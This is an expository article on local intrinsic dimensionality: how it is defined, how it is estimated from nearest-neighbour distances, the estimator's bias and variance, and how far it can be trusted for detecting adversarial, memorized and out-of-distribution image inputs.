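# Local intrinsic dimensionality of individual inputs, and its use to detect adversarial, memorized and out-of-distribution examples

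## Inputs, representations and the detection problem

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast other data accumulate around a single data point as distance from it grows. In simple cases, it equals the number of independent ways in which the nearby data can vary. Older measures of the same family mostly described whole data sets. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) traces the present form, which uses the distances from one point to the others, to 2017 papers by Michael Houle. Much of the interest since then has come from people who want to detect bad inputs to machine-learning systems. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) lists outliers, adversarial examples and machine-written text among the things that LID estimates can help detect. All these uses raise the question of when an unusual LID is evidence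 that something is wrong with an input, and when it only reflects what sort of input it is.

### From a picture to a point

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of brightness values. Reading the grid row by row gives a list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Colour triples the count, because each pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value. Photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. The number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, D. It depends on the file format as much as on the scene, and resizing the picture changes it.

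Each layer of a neural network also produces a list of numbers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are also the coordinates of a point, in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has outputs. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and divides it into 26 stages, from the raw input to a final layer of ten numbers that sum to one. Each photograph therefore corresponds to 26 points, each in a different space, and its neighbours can differ between spaces. Two photographs of frogs against different backgrounds can be far apart as pixels but close together near the end of the network,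 where the activations mostly reflect the class.

### Many coordinates, few degrees of freedom

COIL-20, an old and widely used image collection, shows how redundant these coordinates can be. It contains photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees, which gives 72 per object. Each photograph has 16,384 pixel values, but photographs of the same object differ only in the angle of rotation. As the object makes a full turn, its point traces a closed curve through pixel space. *Unsupervised Functional Data Analysis via Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* (2020) therefore treats the 72 photographs of an object as samples from a one-dimensional circle. Because the curve bends through pixel space, averaging two of the photographs pixel by pixel produces a point off the curve, a double exposure that matches no real view of the object.

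Each additional factor that varies independently adds a dimension. *Group Invariant Spectral Embedding* (2026) pastes two turntable objects side by side in all 5,184 combinations of their angles. The two rotations make the underlying shape a torus, the surface of a ring, where a position takes two numbers. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) also vary the turntable pictures' size and rotation within the frame, for three dimensions in all. They also use simple drawn shapes (a square, an ellipse, a heart) that vary in size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position, which gives four dimensions in an ambient space of 4,096.

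The lower-dimensional curved set that real data supposedly lie on or near is usually called the data manifold. A point at some distance from it, like the double exposure, is off-manifold.

Nobody can list all the factors that vary across ordinary photographs, and the data manifold remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two observations that support it. Any photograph can be changed slightly, for example by making it a little brighter, and still be a believable photograph, while pixels drawn at random almost never form a recognizable picture. They then estimated the dimension, first on synthetic pictures of a dog from an image generator with only ten free inputs. The true dimension could not exceed ten, and the estimates settled around ten. For ImageNet, with its 150,528 coordinates,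 the same method gave between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours of each picture it used. For MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, it gave 7 to 13.

*Transport based embeddings with topological guarantees* (2026) revisits an analysis of turntable pictures in which one object looked much the same from two different angles. After the pictures were projected down to three dimensions, the stretches of curve for those two angles ran into each other, and the analysis found two loops instead of one. Methods that use a picture's nearest neighbours face a similar risk, because some of those neighbours may come from a different part of the manifold.

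### One dimension for the data set, or one for each point

The figure of 43 describes ImageNet as a whole, so it cannot single out any one picture. Pope and colleagues make a local estimate around each picture in a sample, then combine the estimates by averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result. If 10,000 pictures have a local estimate of 20 and one odd picture has 60, the odd picture raises this average from 20 to only about 20.001. Detecting it requires looking at its local estimate before averaging.

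In theory, the dimension of a whole set can reveal even less about individual points. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) compares two standard definitions of intrinsic dimension, one for a whole set and one for a single point. Under the first, a set made of several manifolds has the dimension of the highest-dimensional one, so a curve beside a surface has dimension two, the same as the surface alone. Under the second, a point on the curve has dimension one and a point on the surface has dimension two.

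Image collections do seem to be mixtures of this sort. A handwritten 1 can vary in little besides its slant, while an 8 can also vary in the relative sizes of its loops. Kamkari and colleagues use this simplified example to illustrate local dimension. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of each class separately in six image collections and found a wide spread between classes in all but SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. To rule out noise in the estimator, they repeated the calculation on random subsets of each class. Outside SVHN, the estimates differed far less between subsets of one class than between classes.

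Local dimension is useful because it varies between inputs, but it also varies among normal images, so a detector that flags everything above a fixed value will tend to flag complicated classes first. Kamkari and colleagues add that local dimension depends on both the point and the manifold around it. The same photograph can have one value among pictures of dogs and another among pictures of all kinds, so the choice of reference data affects the result.

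The choice of layer also matters, and Schulte and Rügamer raise a more serious objection here. Most network layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, so they cannot raise the dimension at a point. Yet many studies report estimates that rise through the early layers. Those estimates cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant error. A number computed from activations may still separate good inputs from bad ones, but this would not show that the dimension itself had changed.

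### The inputs people want to flag

*Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) divides anomalous inputs into intentional and unintentional ones. The intentional ones are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In the standard example, a faint pattern is added to a photograph of a panda. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon. The unintentional ones are out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. In one experiment in the survey, a classifier for STL-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, receives unaltered photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

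A machine-made image can be faultless, so the detector's only task is to determine where it came from. For *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) generated images from descriptions of real photographs. One model described each photograph, another condensed the description into a prompt of roughly 35 to 50 words, and three or four image generators from a pool of 42 produced images from the prompt. These images resemble the original photograph in subject, so a detector cannot rely on subject matter to tell them apart.

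A memorized example is a training example that a generative model reproduces nearly exactly. For instance, an image generator given a person's name might reproduce one particular publicity portrait from its training set. The portrait is an ordinary photograph, but the model's near-exact reproduction of it is abnormal and may raise privacy or copyright concerns.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts altered examples into the training data, say stop signs with a small yellow sticker and the label "speed limit", so that the finished model misclassifies any stop sign with such a sticker. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels of existing pictures, for instance from 7 to 1. NIST, the US standards agency, lists poisoning and evasion (the family that includes adversarial examples) among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning.

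There is little reason to expect local intrinsic dimensionality to change in the same way in all these cases. An adversarial attack on a panda photograph alters its pixels, whereas memorizing the photograph or flipping its label leaves them unchanged.

### How to score a detector

A detector scores each input and flags those that score above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of positives, such as attacked inputs, that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of negatives, such as clean inputs, that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To avoid picking a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%.

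A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose detector A scores 1,000 clean images and 100 attacked ones, and ranks them from the highest score down as 10 attacked, 50 clean, 90 attacked and 950 clean. The 50 might be busy scenes that have a high local dimension without being attacked. Ten per cent of the attacked images outrank every clean image and the other 90% outrank 95% of them, so the AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 95.5%. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean images, the threshold must fall among those 50, and the detector catches only 10 of the 100 attacks. Detector B ranks 60 attacked images above every clean one and scatters the other 40 evenly among the clean images. Its AUC is only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, but it catches at least 60 attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

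| | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95.5% | 10% | 100% |
| Detector B | 80% | about 60% | 62% |

Which one is better depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate, which is often very few. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a stream of a million images contains 100 attacks, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50,000 clean images. Attacks are rarely this scarce in laboratory tests; Ma and colleagues, for example, tested on equal numbers of normal, noisy and attacked images. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) makes the same point about ranking detectors by AUC, and notes that anti-virus vendors prefer to quote the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

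The AUC is useful for comparing detectors whose scores are not on a common scale, which is why Gushchin and colleagues rely on it. It can also show that a detector has failed. On their hardest set of processed images, the best conventional detector not trained on their data had an AUC of 55.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a detector with an AUC above 90% does not necessarily catch nine attacks in ten. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reports both measures for an LID-based detector, and in one test the AUC was 92.31% but the detection rate was 60.38%.

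### What the attacker knows

Detection rates for adversarial examples also depend on the kind of attack, because attackers may react to the detector. In an oblivious attack, the attacker tries to fool the classifier without accounting for the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and looks for an input that fools both. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a different model and then tries it on the target.

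An adaptive attacker can ignore the detector, so the best adaptive attack does at least as well as the oblivious one. Any particular adaptive attack may be weak, though, so a detector that withstands it may still fail against a better one.

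## Local dimension as a growth rate of distances

### From volumes to counts

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions the factor is 2^m. Someone who did not know the dimension of a space could therefore work it out from two balls with the same centre. If the radii are r1 and r2 and the volumes V1 and V2, then V2/V1 = (r2/r1)^m, and taking logarithms gives

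m = ln(V2/V1) / ln(r2/r1).

In a data set, the number of points inside a ball can stand in for the ball's volume. *Finding Nearest Neighbors in Growth-restricted Metrics* (Karger and Ruhl, 2002) uses such counts to work out how fast a computer can find the item closest to a query, such as the nearest machine in a peer-to-peer network. Its expansion rate is the largest factor by which the count grows when the radius doubles, over all centres and radii, excluding balls that hold very few points. On a regular m-dimensional grid, the expansion rate is 2^m, so its base-2 logarithm, which later authors call the expansion dimension, is m.

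The expansion rate matches ordinary dimension only loosely. Karger and Ruhl point out that a balanced binary tree can be drawn on a flat page but has a huge expansion rate, because each step outward from the root doubles the number of branches. The expansion rate is also a worst case over the whole data set, so it gives no value for any particular point.

### Houle's definition

Michael Houle, then at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, turned the count into a property of a single point. His 2013 paper, *Dimensionality, Discriminability, Density and Distance Distributions*, extended the expansion dimension to continuous distributions of distances. Later work on adversarial examples usually cites papers from 2017 instead.

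The construction fixes a reference point and replaces volume with probability. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the reference point. With radii r and (1+ε)r, the ball formula becomes

ln(F((1+ε)r) / F(r)) / ln(1+ε).

As ε shrinks to zero, this ratio tends to r·F'(r)/F(r), where F'(r) is the probability density of distances at r. This limit, which Houle writes as ID_F(r), is the growth rate at distance r. The LID of the reference point is the limit of ID_F(r) as r goes to zero.

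A growth rate of 3 means that increasing the radius by 1% takes in about 3% more data. Increasing the radius by 10% takes in 1.21 times as many points if the growth rate stays at 2, but 6.7 times as many if it stays at 20. At the higher rate, a small error in measuring distances can completely change which points count as the nearest. Houle also calls the growth rate indiscriminability, which reflects the idea's origins in search and data mining. In those fields, a high growth rate means that neighbours take a lot of computation to find and are not very informative once found.

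### The correction factor

On a graph of ln F against ln r, the growth rate is the slope. Adding up the slopes between two distances therefore recovers the ratio of the probabilities at those distances. Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, puts this into a representation theorem. For distances r and w,

F(r)/F(w) = (r/w)^LID · G(r),

where G(r) = exp( ∫ (LID − ID_F(t))/t dt ), with the integral running from r to w.

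The ratio would be (r/w)^LID if the growth rate equalled LID at every distance, and G corrects for the distances at which it does not. When r is smaller than w, G is greater than 1 if the growth rate is below LID throughout the interval, and less than 1 if it is above LID throughout. Houle proves that G tends to 1 as w goes to zero, provided that r/w stays above some fixed positive fraction. So, close enough to the reference point, almost any smooth distribution of distances looks like the one produced by uniform data on a manifold of dimension LID.

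How close is close enough depends on the data. Take one-dimensional data that follow the standard bell curve, with one reference point at the centre and another three standard deviations out:

| Distance r, in standard deviations | Growth rate at the centre | Growth rate at the outlying point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Limit (LID) | 1 | 1 |

For the central point, F(1)/F(2) is 0.715. A pure power law with LID 1 would give 0.5, so G is 1.43. At a tenth of the scale, F(0.1)/F(0.2) is 0.5025 and G is 1.005.

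The outlying point has the same LID as the central one, but its growth rate at moderate distances is high because a widening interval around it reaches into the bulk of the data. Houle uses this to define a second-order measure. A point is an inlier if the growth rate near it is below its LID, which means the data thin out with distance, and an outlier if the rate is above its LID, which means the data thicken. On the bell curve, points change from inliers to outliers one standard deviation from the centre, where the curve changes from bending downward to bending upward.

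Being an outlier does not by itself raise a point's LID. The estimated LID of an outlier can still be high, because the estimate uses neighbours at positive distances.

### Small distances as extreme events

Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics that studies rare, very large or very small values, such as the heights of the worst floods. Balkema and de Haan proved one of its main theorems in the 1970s, and Pickands proved it independently. The theorem is that, for a broad class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and the probability it gives to an excess greater than e is (1 + ξe/σ)^(−1/ξ).

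In *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues apply the theorem to nearest-neighbour distances, which are extreme because they are unusually small. Reversing the sign of each distance turns the smallest into the largest. For a point at distance X, less than some small threshold w, the excess is then w − X.

The representation theorem gives the parameters of the generalized Pareto distribution. Near the reference point, F(r)/F(w) is close to (r/w)^LID, so among the points within w, the probability that the shortfall w − r exceeds e is close to (1 − e/w)^LID. This is the generalized Pareto formula with ξ = −1/LID and σ = w/LID, so LID = −1/ξ. The shape parameter ξ is negative because the shortfall has an upper limit of w, reached at distance zero.

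By the same formula, a quarter of the points within distance w lie within w/2 if LID is 2, but only about one in a million do if LID is 20. At an LID of 20, nearly all the neighbours are therefore almost equally far away.

In the 1930s, the mathematician Jovan Karamata expressed F(r) as a power of r times a factor that varies slowly near zero, as a logarithm does. Houle shows that the exponent is LID and that the representation theorem is a special case of Karamata's. Statisticians had been estimating this exponent, which they called the tail index, for decades, so LID estimators already existed.

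### When the limit exists

The most important condition is that F(r) be positive at every r above zero, which means that random data points must be able to fall arbitrarily close to the reference point. This condition fails in a fixed, finite data set, where F is zero out to the nearest neighbour and then rises in jumps. LID is therefore a property of the distribution that produced the data, and a data set gives only an estimate of it. *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* (2026) likewise defines LID for a location and a distance metric, independently of any sample. The condition also fails at an off-manifold point, which has an empty gap around it, so a high estimate there needs its own interpretation.

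For the local dimension to be defined, F must be positive and differentiable near zero, and its growth rate must converge to a finite value as r approaches zero. Positivity alone is not enough. If F(r) = e^(−1/r) near zero, F is positive, but its growth rate is 1/r, which increases without limit as r shrinks.

These smoothness requirements distinguish LID from the pointwise dimension, the single-point definition that Schulte and Rügamer use. The pointwise dimension is the limit of ln F(r)/ln r. Houle shows with l'Hôpital's rule that the two are equal when LID exists, but the pointwise dimension can exist when LID does not. This happens with the Cantor set, formed by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. If data are spread evenly over the set, a share 1/2^n of the data lies within 1/3^n of the left end, so the pointwise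 dimension there is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. But F is flat across every removed gap, so the growth rate keeps dropping to zero at ever smaller distances and has no limit.

### An even sheet, a trough and a spike

Suppose data are spread evenly over a flat m-dimensional sheet. Around an interior point, F(r) = c·r^m for some constant c, as long as the ball of radius r does not reach the sheet's edge. The derivative is c·m·r^(m−1), so the growth rate r·F'(r)/F(r) is m at every such distance. The constant cancels, so the growth rate does not depend on how densely the data cover the sheet, nor does it depend on the ambient dimension. At a point on a straight edge of the sheet, a small ball contains half as much data, which halves c and leaves LID at m.

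Now suppose the density falls to zero at the reference point in proportion to distance^a, where a > 0. A thin shell at distance s has a volume proportional to s^(m−1), so it holds an amount of data proportional to s^(m−1+a). Adding up the shells out to r gives F(r) proportional to r^(m+a), so LID is m + a. On a surface (m = 2) with a = 2, LID is 4, although every data point lies on the surface.

If a is negative, the density rises to infinity at the reference point. The calculation still holds if a is greater than −m, since a sharper spike would contain an infinite amount of data. LID is again m + a, which is now less than m. For example, it is 1 when m = 2 and a = −1. If some fraction of the data are exact duplicates of the reference point and the rest spreads smoothly around it, F(r) tends to that fraction as r shrinks while r·F'(r) tends to zero, so LID is 0.

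Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, draw three point sets that all lie in the plane but have LIDs of 1, 2 and 4. In each set, they start with a disc that holds about 120 points and enlarge its radius by 40%. By the power law, the larger disc should hold about 168 points when LID is 1, 235 when it is 2, and 461 when it is 4.

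A trough or a spike changes LID only under narrow conditions. LID stays at m as long as the density tends to a positive, finite value at the reference point, even if that value is low or the density changes tenfold a short distance away. Moving the reference point slightly off the bottom of the trough also brings LID back to m, because the density there is no longer zero. At distances much larger than the shift, though, the growth rate stays near m + a, so neighbours collected at those distances would give much the same estimate for both points.

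### Density and topological dimension

Because c cancels, LID does not depend on how crowded a neighbourhood is, only on how the crowding changes with distance. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two points that match on three density measures: each has 50 neighbours within the same distance, a mean distance to those neighbours of 0.19, and a smoothed density estimate of 0.92. The points' LID estimates are 4.36 and 1.53, and the higher one belongs to the point that represents an adversarial example. The illustration is constructed, so it shows that LID can carry information that density lacks, but not that real attacks produce this pattern.

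A piece of a surface never has a higher topological dimension (the ordinary count of directions in which one can move within a shape) than the full surface, but it can have a higher LID. For example, if data is spread evenly over a surface and each point is kept with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the reference point, LID there rises from 2 to 4. Karger and Ruhl had already found that a subset's expansion rate can likewise exceed that of the set containing it. Thinning the data uniformly at random doesn't change LID, because it leaves F unchanged.

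The LID of a point can differ from the number of variables needed to represent it. At the bottom of the trough, two variables fix every position, but LID is 4. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* describes the LID of a point as the minimum number of latent variables, or hidden factors, needed to represent it. This common description is correct for the even sheet but not at the bottom of the trough.

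LID also does not have to be a whole number, because the exponent a can be fractional. A surface with a = 0.3 has an LID of 2.3 at the trough. Ma and colleagues therefore treat LID as only a rough indication of the dimension of the submanifold that would best fit the nearby data.

Where shapes of different dimension meet, the lowest dimension determines the limit. Suppose a hair touches a sheet at the reference point and carries 1% of the data, so that F(r) = 0.01r + 0.99r² in suitable units. LID is 1, because the term in r outweighs the term in r² as r approaches 0. But the growth rate is 1.91 at r = 0.1 and falls to 1.09 only at r = 0.001. A sample with no neighbours that close would make the point look two-dimensional.

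### The dimension of the whole set

Hausdorff dimension, a classical global measure, describes how coverings of a set by small balls behave as the balls shrink. Houle proves that, if LID exists at almost every point of a manifold, the manifold's Hausdorff dimension lies between the lowest and highest of those LID values. A single number can represent them all only when local dimension is the same at almost every point, a property called exact dimensionality. Chelly and colleagues note that, in practice, global estimates tend to be higher than local ones, because describing a whole data set usually takes more degrees of freedom than describing its parts.

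The distinction between local and global dimension is clearer for definitions than for estimators. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) objects to classifying estimators as local or global, because one can average local estimates over a data set or run a global method on a small part of it.

### The choice of distance

F is a distribution of distances, so LID depends on how we measure them, but some changes have no effect. Multiplying every distance by ten rescales r and leaves the growth rates unchanged. Replacing straight-line distance with city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences along each coordinate, changes the shape of a ball, but its volume still grows as the same power of r, so evenly spread data keep the same LID.

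Raising distances to a power changes LID. Houle derives the general rule that the growth rate under the original distance equals the growth rate under the transformed distance times a factor that depends only on the transformation. For squared distance the factor is 2, so squaring halves LID, even though every point keeps the same neighbours in the same order. Replacing x with ln(x+1) leaves LID unchanged, because the two are almost equal near zero, but it raises the growth rate at an original distance of 1 by about 39%.

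Squared distances come up with neural networks because activations are often compared by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. For lists scaled to length one, cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance, so switching from straight-line to cosine distance halves every LID.

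## Estimating local dimension from a few neighbours

LID has to be estimated from the distances between the reference point and its neighbours in the data set. The two-ball formula needs only two of these distances. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* describes one such estimator, MADA, which compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the (k/2)-th. The larger ball holds twice as many points, so the estimate is ln 2 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances. Ignoring the other distances makes the estimate less accurate. On a 20-dimensional cube, *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* reports a typical error of 6.9 for MADA, against 5.5 for the standard estimator, which uses every distance.

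### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Write m for the LID of the reference point and suppose the power law holds exactly out to a radius w. A neighbour inside that radius then lies within distance r with probability (r/w)^m, so the probability density of its distance is m·r^(m−1)/w^m. For k independent neighbours at distances r_1 to r_k, the logarithm of the joint density is

k·ln m + (m − 1)·Σ ln(r_i/w) − k·ln w.

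The maximum-likelihood estimate is the m that makes the observed distances most probable. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives k/m + Σ ln(r_i/w) = 0. With the distance to the farthest neighbour, r_k, in place of w, the solution is

LID estimate = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(r_i/r_k) ]^(−1),

or minus the inverse of the mean log-ratio. If the neighbours are all nearly as far away as the farthest one, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large.

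If an input's five nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms of the ratios of these distances to the largest are −0.693, −0.357, −0.223, −0.105 and 0. Their mean is −0.276, and the estimate is −1 divided by this mean, or 3.63. Moving the farthest neighbour from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers the estimate to 2.84, because that distance enters every ratio.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived essentially the same formula in a different way. They assumed that the density is constant in a small ball and treated the number of points within distance t as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently at some rate. The rate depends on both the density and the dimension, but maximizing the likelihood over both gives an estimate of the dimension that does not depend on the density. They wanted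 one dimension for a whole data set, so they averaged the estimates over all its points. Amsaleg and colleagues (2015) derived the formula from the power law of distances, as above, and kept a separate estimate for each point. They also identified the formula as the Hill estimator of the tail index.

Ma and colleagues divide the sum of logarithms by k, as above. Levina and Bickel divide it by k − 1, because the farthest neighbour always contributes zero, and mention dividing by k − 2 to remove bias. For the five distances, the three versions give estimates of 3.63, 2.90 and 2.18.

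### How far off a single estimate can be

The error has an exact form when the power law holds. For each of the k − 1 nearer neighbours, m·ln(r_k/r_i) behaves like an independent draw from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum of these draws follows a Gamma distribution with shape k − 1, and the estimate is k·m divided by that sum. Levina and Bickel use the fact that the inverse of such a sum has mean 1/(k − 2) and variance 1/((k − 2)²(k − 3)). The version that divides by k therefore has

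mean = m·k/(k − 2) and standard deviation = m·k/((k − 2)·√(k − 3)).

The bias is upward because a sum that happens to be small raises the estimate more than an equally large excess lowers it. Amsaleg and colleagues give the usual large-sample approximation for the standard deviation, m/√k, which is too optimistic for small neighbourhoods:

| k | Upward bias, as a share of m | Standard deviation, as a share of m | Approximation 1/√k |
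|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 118% | 45% |
| 10 | 25% | 47% | 32% |
| 20 | 11% | 27% | 22% |
| 30 | 7% | 21% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 3% |

Suppose one point has a true dimension of 10 and another has 15. With 20 neighbours each, the middle 90% of estimates runs from 7.5 to 16.1 for the first point and from 11.2 to 24.1 for the second. The first point gets the higher estimate about 11% of the time. A threshold that flags 5% of points of dimension 10 catches only about half of those of dimension 15. These figures are for a perfect power law, with no curvature, edges or noise.

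Dividing by k − 2 instead of k would remove the bias but leave the overlap unchanged, since it shrinks every estimate by the same factor. The choice matters when estimating the dimension itself or comparing estimates obtained with different k. It also matters when averaging over many points, because averaging reduces the scatter of individual estimates but not their common bias of 11%.

With 100 neighbours, the point of dimension 10 would get the higher estimate only about 0.2% of the time. Amsaleg and colleagues tested their estimators on distances drawn from power laws with dimensions from 2 to 128, and concluded that estimates stabilize at around 100 samples. But distances in real data rarely follow a power law out to the hundredth neighbour.

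### Why not use more neighbours?

A larger k reduces the variance but widens the neighbourhood. As the number of neighbours within a fixed radius increases, the definition of the growth rate implies that the mean of ln(w/r_i) tends to the average of 1/(growth rate) at the neighbours' distances. So the estimate tends to the harmonic mean of those growth rates, the same kind of average that Pope and colleagues used to combine local estimates. This mean equals LID only if the growth rate equals its limiting value throughout the neighbourhood.

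The difference can be large on the bell curve, where every point has an LID of 1. If the neighbourhood contains 20% of the data, the estimate tends to 0.99 at the centre and 2.7 at the point three standard deviations out. More data within the same radius would not close this gap. If the neighbourhood shrinks to 1% of the data, the estimate at the outlying point drops to about 1.4.

Shrinking the neighbourhood takes a lot of data when the dimension is high. Halving the radius that holds k neighbours in dimension m requires 2^m times as many points, or about a million times as many when m is 20. On a 20-dimensional cube, Amsaleg and colleagues got an average estimate of 12.4 from 1,000 points and only 14.5 from 10,000. The cube is flat and evenly filled, so the estimates fall short because the neighbourhoods extend past its faces, where there are no data. Levina and Bickel left out points near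 the edges of their data, but this helped little. They attribute the underestimates mainly to the lack of points close enough to each other.

Wide neighbourhoods can also raise the estimate. The Swiss roll is a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Amsaleg and colleagues got an average estimate of 2.49 with 1,000 points on it. Some of the neighbours probably came from the next turn of the roll. With 10,000 points, the average was 1.96.

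The best k therefore depends on the data. *On the Use of Bagging* tried nine values from 5 to 72 on 19 synthetic data sets of 2,500 points each, with known dimensions from 1 to 30. The best k was 72, the largest value tried, on an S-shaped sheet of dimension 2, but 19 on the 20-dimensional cube and 14 on a 30-dimensional box. Even with k = 14, the typical error on the box was about 10. A large k does the most harm in high dimensions, where it would also help most because the scatter of the estimates is proportional to m.

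The local dimension of data can depend on the scale at which it is measured, so an estimate is hard to interpret without its k. A long, thin ribbon is two-dimensional at distances below its width and looks one-dimensional beyond it. Levina and Bickel saw the same effect with points scattered closely around a line in five dimensions. A sample of 100 points looked like a line, while 2,000 were dense enough to show the spread around it. They chose to average the estimates for k from 10 to 20. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, explicitly treat k as a scale. In the representations that vision models produce for photographs, the average estimate fell as k grew. They found that the representations form distinct clusters when viewed as a whole, which makes distances more uneven and so lowers the estimate.

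Estimates for images can exceed the number of ways in which the images vary. Levina and Bickel's estimator gave 3.1 for 481 video frames of a rotating hand, which lie along a one-dimensional curve, and 4.3 for pictures of an artificial face that varied in three ways. They considered both results reasonable because representing the different poses takes several basis images. But the number of basis images reflects how many directions the curve bends through, and the curve itself is still one-dimensional. Sharp edges may explain part of the excess. When an edge moves by t pixels, the number of pixels that change is proportional to t, so the straight-line distance between the two pictures grows as √t. By the rule for powers of distances, this doubles the local dimension at scales above a pixel.

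Differences between estimates can reflect more than noise. For MNIST digits with k = 1,000, Amsaleg and colleagues found a mean estimate of 6.3 and a standard deviation of 2.7 across 10,000 images. Sampling error under the ideal model would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2. The digits therefore differ in the spacing of their neighbours, although a neighbourhood of 1,000 images out of 70,000 may be too large to reveal much about the limit at zero distance.

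### Neighbours from a minibatch

Searching a large data set for the nearest neighbours of every input is slow. Ma and colleagues, who use this estimator to detect adversarial images, therefore search only a random minibatch of 100 clean examples. They use k = 20 for two of their image collections and k = 30 for the third.

The 20 nearest neighbours in a minibatch of 100 are a fifth of the data, so if the full set had 50,000 images, the 20th neighbour in the minibatch would be about as far away as the 10,000th in the full set. By the power law, that is 500^(1/m) times the distance to the 20th neighbour in the full set, which is 22 times as far at dimension 2, 1.9 times at dimension 10 and 1.4 times at dimension 20. The neighbourhood isn't local even at high dimension, where a small increase in radius takes in many more points. A minibatch from CIFAR-10 holds about ten images of each class,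 so at least about half of the 20 neighbours must belong to a different class from the input.

Ma and colleagues argue that minibatch estimates will resemble those from the full data set as long as the neighbours stay near the input. Neighbours that make up a fifth of the data will often be too far away to meet that condition. Ma and colleagues also expect smaller minibatches to increase the variance. But under the ideal model the variance depends only on k, so a smaller minibatch with the same k mainly changes the radius, and with it the bias. The variance is already large at k = 20, where the difference between estimates for the same image from two separate minibatches has a standard deviation of about 38% of m.

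The authors acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, and rely on the detector's training to compensate. They chose k for its detection performance, and found that minibatches of 1,000 improved detection further. The estimate here measures something closer to the growth rate at the scale of whole classes than to LID.

### Getting more out of the same neighbours

Changing the formula alone improves the estimate little. The method of moments, which Amsaleg and colleagues also studied, uses the average distance instead of the average logarithm. Under the power law, the average of r/w is m/(m + 1), so an observed average of a gives an estimate of a/(1 − a). For the five distances above, a is 0.78 and the estimate is 3.55, close to the earlier 3.63. Versions of the method that average higher powers of the distances have a larger variance, and in large samples even the best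 version only matches the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimator. At dimension 10, the version that uses the plain average has a variance less than 1% above that of the maximum-likelihood estimator.

Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities*, looked for more measurements within the same neighbourhood. Twenty neighbours give 20 distances to the reference point and another 190 between pairs of neighbours. Simply estimating the dimension at each neighbour as well and combining the results causes a problem at the edge of the neighbourhood, because a neighbour there has close neighbours of its own outside it. Including those points widens the neighbourhood, while leaving them out replaces short distances with longer ones and strongly lowers the estimate.

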